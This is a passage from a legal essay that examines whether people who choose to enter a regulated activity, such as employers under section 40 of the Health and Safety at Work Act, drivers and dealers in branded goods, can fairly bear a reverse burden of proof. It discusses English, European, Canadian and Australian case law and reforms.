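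Tuckey relied on a different ground to move from the duty to the burden of proof. Once the prosecution had shown a failure to meet the standard, he wrote, it was "not unjustifiable or unfair" to place the burden on a duty holder "who has created or is in control of the risk". But someone can create a risk without accepting a rule about proof. Davies's choice to enter the trade does not settle whether section 40 was valid, even if one argues that he accepted it along with the other controls because it had been in the Act since 1974 and anyone entering the trade could read it. The court was deciding whether Parliament could fairly impose section 40, and a person can accept all valid controls without showing that this one is valid.

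At paragraph 16 of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Davies (David Janway)* (2002), Tuckey quoted Cory's reasons in the Canadian case *Wholesale Travel*. CMS mentions those reasons only in connection with the line between regulatory offences and true crimes, but the wording of paragraph 25 also closely resembles what Cory and Iacobucci had said about accepting the terms of a regulated field. Like Iacobucci, Tuckey accepted that the reverse burden was an inroad into the presumption of innocence and used the duty holder's choice of work to help justify it.

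### How much choice can carry alone

The third reason depends on the first. If no law regulated the hire of diggers, Davies would still have chosen the work, but he would have had no controls to accept. The need to protect people at work, however, exists regardless of anyone's choice.

Suppose prosecutors could charge any employer they liked and require it to prove that nobody had been at risk. Few people would think this fair, even though each employer would have chosen its trade as freely as Davies did. Since everyone in a trade chose to enter it, something other than that choice has to show which of them has a case to answer.

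The fourth reason, about knowledge, hardly applied to Davies. Tuckey had in mind complex cases with "state of the art technology", where the regulator might never find out what the defendant had done. Davies's case involved a reversing digger, so inspectors could examine the machine and question the driver, and an expert could tell the jury whether someone should have guided him. Davies may have known things that they did not, such as what he had told his workers about reversing, but an evidential burden would have given him a strong reason to mention them. The other arguments, that Davies ran the business and made money from it, support giving him a duty of care but not reversing the burden of proof.

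Tuckey's worry about the focus of trials also looks weaker in practice. Despite section 40, HSE advises prosecutors to present evidence of what the defendant could reasonably have done, because they may lose the chance once their case closes and the judge may need to know at sentencing how far the defendant fell short. So trials already deal with the regulator's view of what should have happened. But presenting such evidence is much easier than making a jury sure of it, and prosecutors might fail to convict even a careless operator of a complicated plant. This difficulty is the best argument for a legal burden, and it applies whether or not the defendant chose the work.

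That leaves prison. Tuckey called its absence "undoubtedly an important factor", and choice cannot replace it, because choice justifies fines more easily than prison.

Section 40 would lose less of its justification if choice were the missing reason instead, because the danger and the defendant's knowledge would be the same. Someone forced to run a yard could complain that the state had put him where he might have to prove his innocence. Davies could not make that complaint because he chose the work. Choice therefore answers an objection to the reverse burden, but it gives no positive reason for making a defendant prove his innocence.

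### Chargot: an accident without a known cause

The House of Lords approved *Davies* in *R v Chargot* (2008). Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. CMS's *R v Chargot* recounts that nobody saw the accident and investigators never established its precise cause. They did find that Riley had not been wearing a seat belt, and that nobody had provided training or safety helmets or carried out a risk assessment. A jury convicted two companies and a director, who was fined £75,000 and ordered to pay £100,000 in costs.

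The defendants argued that the prosecution should have to prove specifically what they had done or failed to do. The Lords held that it only had to prove that people were exposed to a material risk. They also held that the accident could be evidence of that risk. When someone is injured at work, Lord Hope said, "the facts will speak for themselves". HSE's *Drafting informations* quotes this passage along with his qualification that, when nobody was hurt, the prosecution must identify the risk and prove it by analysing the facts.

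Hope also argued from acceptance. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes him as saying that employers "may reasonably be expected to accept the general principles" behind their duties and "to have the means of fulfilling that responsibility". He compared employers to the traders in branded goods in *Johnstone* (2003). His version is more careful than Tuckey's, because Hope does not claim that employers actually accepted anything. It also stops at step 4, since both the principles and the means concern preventing accidents, not proving afterwards that one tried.

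Hope thought Tuckey had reached the right decision "essentially for the right reasons", but had "difficulty" with some of paragraph 26, particularly its third sentence. That appears to be the sentence in which Tuckey said there might be real issues about whether a defendant had breached the safety standard, "for example where the cause of an accident is unknown or debatable". The cause of Riley's accident was unknown, and Hope did not think this left the breach in doubt. *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green and Moody, 2021) points out that Hope treated an injury as itself showing that the employer had failed to ensure safety, and said that the effect of the reverse burden "must be understood against that background".

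This can be taken as support for section 40, because an employer whose worker has died has something to explain. But it also weakens Tuckey's second reason, which counted the prosecution's opening task as a safeguard and insisted that it was "not a formality". After *Chargot* that task is close to a formality whenever someone is hurt, and the defendant carries the burden on nearly every question of fault. That was probably not unfair to firms that had provided no training and assessed no risks. But a careful firm in the same position would have to show that it had taken every reasonable precaution against an accident that nobody could explain.

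The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 removed Tuckey's fifth reason by introducing prison sentences of up to two years. Hope did not think the heavier penalties made the burden disproportionate, given the purpose of the legislation. With one of Tuckey's reasons gone and another much weaker, the justification for the reverse burden now depends more on that purpose, the defendant's choice to do the work and the defendant's knowledge.

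### AH Ltd: the nursing home's challenge

In 2015 a nursing home resident died after scalding water ran into her bath while two carers were washing her. Prosecutors alleged that the valve controlling the water temperature was the wrong type, defective and unserviced, and that the staff had not received adequate training. They charged AH Ltd, which owned the home, and a director whom the judgment calls Mr SJ. Before trial, both asked for a ruling that section 40 imposed only an evidential burden. The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) sets out their arguments in detail.

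The company's barrister, Jamas Hodivala, argued that reasonable practicability was part of the offence, not a defence to it, so section 40 made the accused disprove the offence itself. HSE also says in its guidance that the phrase qualifies the duty. Hodivala said Tuckey had recognised this but had then called it a "defence" throughout his reasoning. The criticism of Tuckey's language was fair, but it did not answer his main point. Tuckey had said that what mattered was the risk of convicting someone despite a reasonable doubt, and he had tried to justify that risk under either label.

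Hodivala had a stronger argument about how investigations work. Inspectors have wide powers, and the volume of prosecution material in this case showed how much they could collect. Since 1994, courts have been able to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, which they could not do when Parliament passed the 1974 Act. Both sides call experts in almost every safety prosecution. Hodivala added that similar reasoning had led the Court of Appeal to reconsider a reverse burden in corruption cases in *Webster* (2010). These points weaken the argument from knowledge, though more for a bath valve, which any engineer can test, than for an unusual industrial process.

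He also pointed out that road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018, yet the prosecution must prove careless driving and causing death by dangerous driving. He was answering anyone who might defend section 40 with accident statistics, but the comparison is also a problem for the licensing rationale. Drivers choose a dangerous activity, hold an actual licence and control the car. They satisfy the first four steps about as clearly as anyone could, and Parliament still left the burden with the prosecution. A defender of section 40 could say that bad driving happens in public, while a badly run workplace may look normal from outside. That distinction is reasonable, but it again concerns access to evidence.

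### The line between regulatory offences and true crimes

Hodivala's other main argument was that regulatory offences do not deserve different treatment from true crimes. He relied on *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010), in which the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, called the distinction "familiar but misleading". Regulators often depend on ordinary criminal offences, such as lying in an application for a licence. In *Sweet v Parsley*, Lord Diplock described regulated activities as ones involving potential danger, a description that would also fit possessing a gun without a certificate. Lord Diplock had elsewhere contrasted regulatory offences with laws about the everyday life of ordinary citizens, but safety offences affect how millions of people do their daily work.

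The Commission also found the courts' classifications hard to explain. Judges had held that departing from an approved building plan was truly criminal, even though the offence covered changes that made the building safer. They had said the same of using a radio station without a licence. But they had held that selling a lottery ticket to a child under 16 was not truly criminal, although it carried up to two years in prison. The Commission saw no principled difference between these cases. It suspected that judges were really responding to worries about whether prosecutors behaved fairly.

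If the Commission is right, calling the 1974 Act "regulatory" does little to justify section 40, but the licensing rationale can survive without that label. Glover also thinks courts draw the line badly when they rely on stigma, and would base it on choice and danger instead. The Commission used a similar distinction to set the scope of its paper. It included offences by chemists, because a licensed trade already linked them to each other, but excluded those by illegal drug dealers, who mostly identify themselves only by committing the offence. Part of the Commission's task was to consider whether courts should be able to add a due diligence defence to criminal offences, with the burden of proof on the accused, so the paper was not a case against reverse burdens.

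The remark about daily work is more damaging. If the Act covers most people's working lives, people often enter a regulated field just to earn a living, and their choice to enter it is weak evidence of what they agreed to.

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal without having to resolve any of this, because the Lords had expressly approved *Davies* in *Chargot*. That approval may have been *obiter* (not strictly needed to decide the case), but only "in the limited sense" that the Lords had faced a slightly different question, and the Court held that it was binding. It reached the same conclusion for Mr SJ, who unlike the company could go to prison, because Parliament had already introduced prison sentences when the Lords approved *Davies*. The Court said that the burden was not disproportionate, but it dealt with the whole challenge in only three paragraphs. *AH Ltd* is therefore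 good authority that *Davies* is still the law, but it adds almost nothing to the reasons for it.

Reform has not come from elsewhere either. According to the project page for the Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts*, the government put some of the regulatory proposals into guidance for departments, and the rest of the project is on hold. Safety managers still learn *Davies* as the justification for section 40. A 2023 legal column in the trade magazine SHP quotes Tuckey to explain the burden to them.

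### The factory operator, step by step

The licensing rationale fits a larger business better than it fits Davies. Take a company that opens a factory today to press metal parts.

| Step | The factory operator |
|---|---|
| 1. Choice to enter | It opened long after section 40 became law, and could have invested in something else. |
| 2. Knowledge of hazard and regulation | Presses and forklifts are obviously dangerous, and any manufacturer expects safety law and inspectors. |
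| 3. Gain and control | It keeps the profits, and it chooses the machines, the layout, the training and the pace of work. |
| 4. Duties | Codes of practice and guidance from HSE and the industry describe most of the precautions it should take. |
| 5. Proof | It can compare what it did with those codes, and keep records that show it. |

Step 1 is weakest for the sole trader. A company with money to invest can choose between a factory, a warehouse and a portfolio of shares. A man who knows diggers may have no other way to earn a decent living, and moving to another trade would not free him from the reversed burden, because the Act covers employers in general. He could avoid most of it by taking a job with someone else, since an employee's main duty under the Act is to take reasonable care, and the prosecution has to prove that the employee did not. This supports Tuckey's emphasis on being in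 charge, since section 40 falls mostly on those who run the work. But it is a lot to ask a man to give up his own business to get the ordinary burden of proof.

The penalties also affect a manufacturer and Davies differently. Green and Moody report that the average fine per conviction rose from £27,000 in 2014/15 to £110,000 in 2019/20, sums that a manufacturer can plan for. In Davies's case, the prosecution's costs exceeded the fine.

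Directors also fit step 1 imperfectly, because they may have joined the company after its decision to enter. To convict a director, the prosecution must prove consent, connivance or neglect, which is a real protection. But it must also establish the company's offence, and section 40 makes that easier. In principle, a director could go to prison even if the jury was unsure whether the company could reasonably have done more.

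Tuckey's phrase "probably for gain" allows for exceptions at step 3. One of the precedents on the meaning of "risk" listed in Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v* is a prosecution of the trustees of the Science Museum, a public institution. Control is also limited, because operators usually have more control over their machines than over the people around them. Davies gave the order that brought the JCB into the yard, but he had also told the subcontractor that he could go home.

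The codes of practice make step 5 much more tolerable, although they can also count against the operator. If the prosecution proves that the operator did not follow a relevant provision of an approved code, the court will find a breach unless the operator shows that it met the requirement in another way. But the operator can read the code before it switches on the first press. Section 40 requires it to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable, which is much easier when engineers and inspectors broadly agree on what the precautions are.

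That agreement is strongest in old trades, where inspectors know about as much as operators do, so the argument from knowledge is weak. Tuckey thought prosecutors would most need the reverse burden against defendants using new and complicated technology, because only the defendant might understand it. Those defendants are also the least likely to have a code that sets out how much care is enough.

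## Drivers and dealers in branded goods

Drivers accept the conditions of a regulated activity more literally than factory owners do, because they pass a test and receive a licence they can lose. Motoring law is therefore where one would most expect judges to say that people accept a burden of proof by taking up an activity. Judges in Britain and Strasbourg have said that drivers accept considerable obligations, but in the two leading cases the obligation was to tell the police who was driving, and the prosecution still had to prove the offence.

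### The duty to name the driver

In the early hours of 3 June 1999, police went to a superstore in Dunfermline, Scotland, about the suspected theft of a bottle of gin. The suspect, Margaret Brown, seemed drunk and said she had come by car. Section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a car's keeper to tell the police who was driving at the time of an alleged offence. When officers asked Brown who had been driving, she replied "It was me", and then failed a breath test.

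Scotland's High Court of Justiciary held that prosecutors could not use Brown's answer to the police, because the law had forced her to incriminate herself. In *Brown v Stott (Procurator Fiscal, Dunfermline)* (2000), the Privy Council disagreed. Lord Bingham pointed out that the police could ask only one simple question, that the penalty for refusing to answer was moderate and did not include prison, and that drivers already had to blow into a breathalyser, which also produces evidence against them. He added that everyone who owns or drives a car "know[s] that by doing so they subject themselves to a regulatory regime".

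Bingham said the regime exists because cars can cause grave injury. He did not mean that driving is a favour to which the state may attach any condition it likes. He also noticed that the idea of acceptance does not cover everyone the police may question. Section 172 applies to anyone who may know who was driving, and a bystander has not impliedly accepted any rules about cars. This did not trouble him, because someone who was neither the owner nor the driver would not incriminate himself by answering.

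In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by fifteen votes to two against two English motorists who had challenged the duty to tell police who was driving a speeding car. A speed camera had caught Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 mph on a stretch of motorway with a temporary limit of 40. He admitted that he was driving, failed to have the admission excluded from his trial, and was fined £100. Idris Francis, whose car had done 47 mph in a 30 mph zone, refused to say who was driving and was fined £750 for the refusal. The court held that people who choose to keep and drive cars "can be taken to have accepted certain responsibilities and obligations", including the duty to identify the driver.

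The judges did not endorse reverse burdens, although the wording is very close to Cory's and Glover's. They noted that the prosecution still had to prove speeding beyond reasonable doubt, and they found no separate issue to decide about the presumption of innocence. A keeper who knows who was driving can always meet the duty to name the driver, just as Fitzpatrick could always meet his duty to fill in his fishing logs. The nearest thing to a reverse onus in the case was a defence for a keeper who "shows" that he did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. The Court counted this defence as a safeguard and did not discuss how convincingly the keeper had to show it.

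Judge Egbert Myjer, dissenting, called the majority's theory "implied consent". Under the Court's own case law, people can give up fair-trial rights only if they do so unambiguously, and buying a car does not unambiguously waive the right to silence. Yet Myjer did not object to laws in other European countries that presume the registered owner was driving unless the owner rebuts it. He rejected the argument from acceptance but was content with something close to a reverse onus, while the majority used that argument to justify something else, so the argument and support for a reverse onus are evidently separable.

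### Asleep in a locked van

The burden of proof was at issue in *Sheldrake v DPP*. According to the East Anglian Daily Times' *driver human rights court victory*, police found Sheldrake asleep and over the alcohol limit in his locked van in an Essex car park in February 2001. It is an offence to be in charge of a vehicle in a public place while over the limit, but section 5(2) of the Road Traffic Act gives a defence to anyone who proves that there was no likelihood of his driving while still over it. The magistrates convicted Sheldrake because he had not persuaded them that he wouldn't have driven, although they did not find that he would have.

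This defence did not exist before 1956. Glover retells a story from a parliamentary debate about a man who parked outside his house without leaving the car's lights on and got rather drunk after dinner. He was in his pyjamas when the police called and asked him to switch the lights on. He did so, and they prosecuted him for being drunk in charge. Parliament responded to public anger about such cases by adding the defence, but required the motorist to prove it.

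In 2003 the Divisional Court of the High Court allowed Sheldrake's appeal by two to one. Lord Justice Clarke thought the offence was meant to stop people who were likely to drive drunk. He therefore considered the likelihood of driving part of the offence's essence, even though Parliament had written it into a defence. In his view, making Sheldrake disprove that likelihood allowed a court to convict him while doubting whether he was likely to drive, which was what made his conduct wrong. On this view, being drunk in charge was "a serious criminal offence involving inherently wrongful conduct", not a breach of a regulatory standard. The court held that road safety did not require a legal burden, and interpreted section 5(2) as imposing only an evidential one.

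On the same day, in *Grundy and Co Excavations Ltd and Another, Regina (on the Application of)* (2003), Clarke and one of his colleagues kept the full legal burden on people accused of felling trees without a licence. Clarke looked to the type of offence to decide the right burden. He saw unlicensed felling as a breach of regulation, whereas a drunk man in a van was accused of something truly criminal and so deserved greater protection.

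The House of Lords restored the legal burden in October 2004. Lord Bingham said that the likelihood of driving was not an ingredient of the offence, but he assumed for the sake of argument that the burden infringed the presumption of innocence, and asked whether it was justified. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* summarises why the Lords thought it was. The burden served the legitimate aim of preventing deaths and injuries caused by unfit drivers, and went no further than necessary. Whether the defendant was likely to drive depended so much on his own knowledge that he was the more appropriate person to prove it. Lord Bingham also took into account that Parliament could have allowed no defence at all, as it had under the earlier law.

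None of these grounds depends on the motorist having chosen to take up driving. Glover regards this as a missed opportunity, and it is surprising that Bingham did not use the licensing rationale. Only four years earlier he had described drivers as submitting to a regulatory regime, and this case involved both a licensed activity and a dispute about the burden of proof.

The ground about the motorist's own knowledge soon looked weaker. In *Crown Prosecution Service v Thompson* (2007), magistrates accepted that Thompson had not intended to drive, either when he got into his vehicle or when police woke him. He said he would not have driven until he felt "alright", but he did not know when his alcohol level would fall below the limit, and no expert gave evidence on this. According to the LCCSA's *Crown Prosecution Service v Paul John Thompson* (2007), a summary by a London solicitors' association,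 the High Court held that his intention was not enough. There had to be no likelihood of his driving while over the limit. Thompson knew his own plans better than anyone, but estimating how fast his body cleared alcohol required a toxicologist, and the prosecution could hire one at least as easily as he could.

### The early member of a banned organisation

The Lords decided *Sheldrake* together with a case about section 11 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to belong to a banned organisation. A member has a defence if he proves that he joined before the ban and has taken no part in the organisation's activities since. A majority read "prove" in this defence as imposing only an evidential burden. Bingham said that the offence was of "extraordinary breadth" and could catch a person "who is innocent of any blameworthy or properly criminal conduct". The offence carried up to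 ten years in prison, compared with three months for being drunk in charge. The defence would also be hard to prove, since banned organisations do not keep records of who has stopped taking part.

The majority gave Parliament's wishes less weight here than in *Sheldrake*. Earlier terrorism Acts had excused a member "if he shows" the same facts, and the 2000 Act changed this to a defence that he must "prove". Glover takes this as a sign that Parliament deliberately increased the burden, but the majority reduced it.

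The licensing rationale would explain the different results rather well. Someone who joins a lawful organisation has not entered a hazardous, regulated activity, and cannot have accepted conditions that arrived with a later ban. Glover explains the results mainly by blame. In his view, a drunk person in charge of a car has done something wrong whether or not he would have driven, while someone who joined the organisation before it was banned may have done nothing wrong. This explanation is odd because Glover also wants courts to stop sorting offences by how much blame they carry.

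### Bootleg compact discs

Dealers in branded goods need no licence to trade, but the Lords came closer to the licensing rationale with them than with drivers. In October 1997 a woman received 519 bootleg concert CDs that Robert Johnstone had posted to her by mistake. Police seized about 500 more discs and cassettes from his home. The discs bore names that the performers had registered as trade marks, so prosecutors charged him under the Trade Marks Act 1994. The Act gives a defence to someone who shows that he believed, on reasonable grounds, that he was not infringing a trade mark.

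In *R v Johnstone (Robert Alexander)* (2003), Lord Nicholls concluded that the defendant should bear the legal burden of proving this. In a passage that Glover quotes, he said that traders in branded products "are aware of the need to be on guard against counterfeit goods". They know they should use reputable suppliers and keep records, and they know the risks if they do not. He also stressed the scale of the problem, with counterfeit and pirated goods making up between 5% and 7% of world trade and costing the British economy an estimated £9 billion a year.

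Nicholls gave a better argument than anything in *Davies* for moving from a duty to a burden of proof, because he identified what connects the two. A trader who buys from a reputable supplier and keeps the invoices has done much of what care requires and already holds the evidence he would need in court. He also has less to prove than an employer under section 40, because he need only show what he believed and why that was reasonable.

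However, the trader does not actually need to have this awareness. In *West Sussex County Council, Regina (on the Application of) v Kahraman* (2006), the High Court said that a defendant cannot rely on being inexperienced or new to the market, or on having seen other traders buy goods in similar circumstances. A new stallholder must therefore meet the same standard as an established wholesaler. This is a reasonable standard of care, since a beginner's fakes harm customers and brand owners just as much, but it is poor evidence that the beginner agreed to prove anything.

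Nicholls's remarks did not decide the case either. Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the Lords agreed to overturn Johnstone's conviction on a different point, that a performer's name on a disc may indicate only who is playing, not who made the disc. Johnstone's offence also carried a maximum sentence of ten years, and Justice La Forest had found five years too much for a reverse burden in *Wholesale Travel*. The terrorism offence had the same ten-year maximum, which the Lords considered a reason to place a lighter burden on the defendant.

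### Glover's general rule

Drawing on these cases, Glover classes an offence as regulatory if it concerns a lawful activity that the defendant entered voluntarily and that poses a serious risk to public health or safety. He argues that courts should normally presume a reverse legal burden is justified for such offences, because the defendant accepted that burden by entering the activity. Don Stuart had objected that calling an offence regulatory should not be enough to shift the burden. Glover replies that the presumption guides courts but can be rebutted.

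Cory used the choice to enter a regulated field to explain why the law may treat regulatory offences differently. Glover also uses it to decide which offences are regulatory. Courts usually look at stigma and at whether the offender can go to prison, but he thinks both are unreliable. The people responsible for thalidomide or the Bhopal disaster face plenty of stigma, and regulation may not work without the threat of prison for failures on that scale. Danger and choice are also easier for a judge to assess than stigma.

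The label "regulatory" can also mislead in the other direction. In *Louis Hardy Charlebois v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2003), a motorist argued unsuccessfully that speeding and going through a red light were only regulatory offences, and so not serious enough for *Brown v Stott* to apply. The motorist treated the label as a reason to demand less of the defendant, whereas Glover treats it as a reason to demand more.

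Glover's rule also reaches further than his examples. Careless driving and causing death by dangerous driving involve a lawful, dangerous and voluntary activity as clearly as being drunk in charge does. If Parliament required every driver in a fatal crash to prove that they had driven carefully, courts applying the rule would start by presuming that the law was fair. The driver could try to rebut that presumption, but Glover gives no test for this, and courts would have to answer nearly all the difficult questions at that stage.

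Glover's own counterexample, the television licence, raises another difficulty. A viewer who buys a licence accepts actual terms, which is more than Davies or Johnstone did. If acceptance justified a reverse burden, the viewer would be a clear case for imposing one. Glover excludes television because it is not dangerous, and for such offences he falls back on the conventional definition, which he has just called inadequate. Cory excepted mundane conduct because people would not suspect that the law regulated it, but television viewers know they need a licence. Danger must therefore supply part of the justification for the burden in Glover's rule, as well as giving people notice that they are entering a regulated field. The more of the justification it supplies, the less anyone needs to claim that the defendant accepted the burden.

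*Johnstone* fits the definition only loosely, because a bootleg concert recording endangers nobody. Glover points out that some counterfeit goods are unsafe, but the offence also covers safe ones, and the £9 billion loss was financial.

Glover also disagrees with Bingham, who denied that driving is a privilege or indulgence granted by the state. Glover suggests that, given the risks, it is quite correct to call it one. The comparison with a licence works better if the state could have refused permission. But Glover would apply his rule even to drivers who never obtained a licence, and it is hard to say in what sense they accepted its conditions.

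### Ashworth's objections

Andrew Ashworth, a criminal law scholar, criticised both *Johnstone* and *Sheldrake* in case notes that Glover answers. He thought the Lords had put "a particular construction" on innocence if it protected someone who joined an organisation before it was banned but not someone who sleeps off a few drinks on the back seat. Glover calls sympathy for the drinker misplaced, because being drunk in charge deserves blame in itself. Lord Carswell had similarly said that people who have drunk too much should make sure they are unable to drive.

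Ashworth's argument is stronger. A person who sleeps in the car because he has decided not to drive has taken a precaution, even if not the best one available. Glover cites an estimated 590 deaths related to drink-driving in 2004. That is a good reason for strict laws against driving drunk, but it does not show how many of the people police find asleep in parked cars would have driven away, which is what the burden of proof in section 5(2) concerns.

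Ashworth also objected that the Lords in *Johnstone* deferred too readily to Parliament, since there was little evidence that it had considered the effect of reverse burdens on the presumption of innocence before the Human Rights Act 1998. Glover thinks *Sheldrake* escapes this criticism. In the debates before the 1956 Act, a peer proposed an amendment that put the onus on the accused, and the minister replied that the government wanted the same thing. This is decent evidence that Parliament meant the motorist to bear the burden, but not that anyone weighed how many innocent motorists would be convicted as a result.

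### People who have to drive

The argument from choice assumes that the defendant could have stayed out of the regulated activity. Judge Stanislav Pavlovschi, the other dissenter in the motorists' case at the European Court of Human Rights, objected to a "blanket" loss of rights for a huge part of the population. He wrote that the state cannot force people in the twenty-first century to ride bicycles or start jogging. Judge Javier Borrego Borrego, who voted with the majority, drew the opposite conclusion from the number of motorists. He reckoned that there might be more than 400 million private vehicles in the Court's member states, and thought it obvious to everyone that by owning and driving a car a citizen undertakes to obey the rules about cars. But he showed only that people know about the rules, not that they have any realistic way to avoid them.

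A home carer who lives in a village without a bus and visits patients across the county could give up driving only by giving up her job. Having a licence and knowing that cars are dangerous does not give her much of a choice about driving. She still has to drive carefully because she could kill someone, and she would have to even if the state had ordered her to drive.

How far her need for the car excuses her from a burden of proof depends on what she would have to prove. She does not need to be drunk in charge of the car, so she can usually avoid the burden in *Sheldrake* by leaving her keys with someone else. She cannot avoid the duty to name the driver, which applies to her as a keeper, but it takes a minute. A law that made her prove after a crash that she had driven carefully would be much harder to defend. She might have to meet that burden however carefully she drove, and because she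 needs the car, she could not avoid the risk by staying at home.

A dealer in branded goods can leave that trade more easily. Someone who finds the trade mark rules too risky can sell unbranded goods instead, and a shop that keeps stocking famous brands usually does so because they sell. The dealer therefore fits the argument from choice and gain better than the carer, although only the carer has a licence.

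## New South Wales: why the burden went back to the prosecution

For more than 25 years, employers in New South Wales bore a burden of proof much like the one in section 40, until the state's parliament returned it to the prosecution. The employers stayed in the same trades and had to take much the same precautions, so the change is a rare chance to see what the burden of proof adds to a duty of care.

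Section 15 of the state's Occupational Health and Safety Act 1983 required every employer to "ensure" the health and safety of its employees, and did not limit that duty to what was practicable. Section 53 gave employers a defence if they proved, on the balance of probabilities, either that compliance was not reasonably practicable or that the offence had causes they could not control or practicably provide against. A replacement Act in 2000 kept this arrangement.

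Victoria's statute made practicability part of the duty itself. In *Chugg v Pacific Dunlop* (1990), Australia's highest court, the High Court, held that prosecutors therefore had to prove practicability.

### Kirk: a death on a farm

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Kirk v Industrial Relations Commission of New South Wales* (2010) concerned a farm near Picton. Graeme Kirk was a director of the company that owned the farm. He had no farming experience and was in poor health, so he left its daily running to Graham Palmer, a manager who had run a large property of his own.

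On 28 March 2001 Palmer set out to deliver three lengths of steel to fencing contractors. He was driving an all-terrain vehicle that the company had bought on his recommendation. A formed road led to the contractors, but for unknown reasons Palmer left it and drove down a steep hillside with no track. The vehicle overturned and killed him.

Prosecutors charged the company with failing to ensure the safety of Palmer and the contractors. They charged Kirk too, because the Act treated a director as guilty of the company's offence unless he proved that he could not influence its conduct or had used all due diligence. The charges mostly repeated the words of the statute and added a reference to the vehicle. For instance, prosecutors alleged a failure to provide necessary information and training but did not specify what Palmer needed to learn.

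The state's Industrial Court, a specialist court for workplace matters, convicted both defendants and fined them a total of A$121,000. In earlier decisions, the court had treated the employer's duty as a guarantee against risk and had not required prosecutors to show that the employer should have taken any particular measure. An employer relying on the defence therefore had to prove that no reasonably practicable measure was left to take.

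The High Court quashed the convictions. Six of the judges held that an employer breaks the duty by failing to take a particular measure, so the charge must identify that measure. The employer then has to prove only that this measure was not reasonably practicable. Because the charges against Kirk and his company identified no measure, the defendants could not know what they had to disprove.

The Court also found an error in the prosecution calling Kirk as its own witness, which the law of evidence forbade even though both sides had agreed to it. Justice Dyson Heydon, who wrote separately, explained that this made it harder for Kirk to prove his defence. The prosecutor had no reason to ask him questions that would help him. Kirk's own lawyer could only cross-examine him, and a court gives little weight to answers that a lawyer draws from a client with leading questions.

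Heydon thought the prosecution absurd, since Palmer knew far more about farm work than Kirk did, and said it was time for the safety regulator "to finish its sport with Mr Kirk". The trial judge had faulted Kirk for not supervising his workers daily. Heydon called the idea that farm owners must do so "astonishing".

The High Court kept the reverse onus but made the burden much narrower than the British one. After *Chargot*, a British prosecutor can prove a risk and leave the employer to answer for every reasonable precaution. Kirk might have failed to meet even the narrower burden. One measure the trial judge had mentioned was an express instruction to follow the vehicle's safety manual. An instruction costs nothing, so Kirk could hardly have proved that giving one was impracticable. But if the charge had named that measure, he could at least have answered that Palmer had probably read the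 manual already, which the trial judge accepted.

The case also fits poorly with the usual arguments for reversing the burden. The company had chosen to own a farm, but it was Palmer who controlled the vehicle and understood the work, and only he knew why he had left the road.

### The national review

The reform was recommended before *Kirk*, the High Court judgment sometimes thought to have caused it. In 2008 Australia's governments agreed to replace their separate safety statutes with a model law, and asked three reviewers what it should contain. The reviewers' first report, *National Review into Model Occupational Health and Safety Laws* (Stewart-Crompton, Mayman and Sherriff, 2008), appeared fifteen months before the judgment.

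The reviewers found that only two of the nine main safety statutes, those of New South Wales and Queensland, reversed the burden of proof, though the High Court later grouped Queensland with the other states. A Queensland defendant could defend itself by proving that it had followed the relevant regulation or code, or that it had managed the risk in another way and taken reasonable precautions.

Unions strongly supported the reverse onus, and almost all the employers who expressed a view opposed it. South Australia, Victoria and Western Australia wanted the prosecution to prove everything, Queensland wanted to keep its own rule, and the other five governments took no position. Earlier inquiries had split too. The Stein Inquiry in New South Wales, one of those that supported the reverse onus, had also recommended removing the Act's only prison sentence.

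Supporters of the reverse onus relied mainly on the duty holder's knowledge. The Industry Commission, a federal advisory body, had said in 1995 that a duty holder could be expected to know more than anyone else about the costs and benefits of its options. Supporters also argued that reverse onuses were common in social legislation, and that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would make convictions too hard to obtain. Opponents relied on the principle that the prosecution must prove a crime. The reviewers noted that exceptions to this principle did not usually involve heavy penalties or prison.

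The reviewers' chapter on the burden of proof does not record anyone arguing that employers should bear the burden because they chose to enter a trade. The rule's defenders evidently did not think they needed that argument.

On the question of knowledge, the reviewers cited *Chugg*, where the High Court accepted that an employer knows its own workplace best. But an inspector sees many workplaces, and may know better how serious a hazard is and how other firms have dealt with it. The Court added that practicability is often a matter of common sense. Once the cause of an accident is clear, the remedy may be obvious too, and the inference against the employer is stronger if it offers no evidence about cost or suitability. So in practice an employer may have to answer the case even where the prosecution bears the legal burden.

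Stewart-Crompton and colleagues also thought the argument about the difficulty of securing convictions gave too little weight to regulators' investigative powers. They suggested that if employers had to prove practicability, fairness might require weakening those powers.

They recommended that the prosecution prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because they were also recommending higher penalties. They had looked for evidence that the reverse onus affected safety or compliance in the two states that used it, and found none.

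New South Wales and Queensland adopted the model law, which took effect in January 2012. The federal government, South Australia, Tasmania and the two mainland territories also adopted it, but their prosecutors already bore the burden of proof. Victoria kept its own statute.

The argument from choice appeared six years later, when the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) asked for the reverse onus back in its *Review of Model WHS Laws 2018* (2018) and quoted the passage in *Davies* about people who have chosen their work. The ACTU still based its case mostly on the employer's knowledge. It also asserted that the change had "predictably" made it harder for prosecutions to succeed, but the footnote to that claim gives no figures, only the words "Stats on reduced prosecutions".

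### Injuries and convictions before and after

The figures below come from Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, and injury rates are the number of serious claims per 1,000 employees.

| | New South Wales | Queensland | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proved practicability before the model law | Employer | Employer | Prosecution |
| Injury rate, 2000–03 average | 17.1 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Injury rate, 2011–12 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 8.4 |
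| Fall in injury rate | 32.5% | 18.7% | 26.3% |
| Successful cases, 2008–09 | 96 | 102 | 107 |
| Successful cases, 2009–10 | 76 | 85 | 134 |
| Successful cases, 2010–11 | 89 | 75 | 76 |
| Successful cases, 2011–12 | 84 | 78 | 100 |
| Successful cases, 2012–13 | 78 | 78 | 77 |

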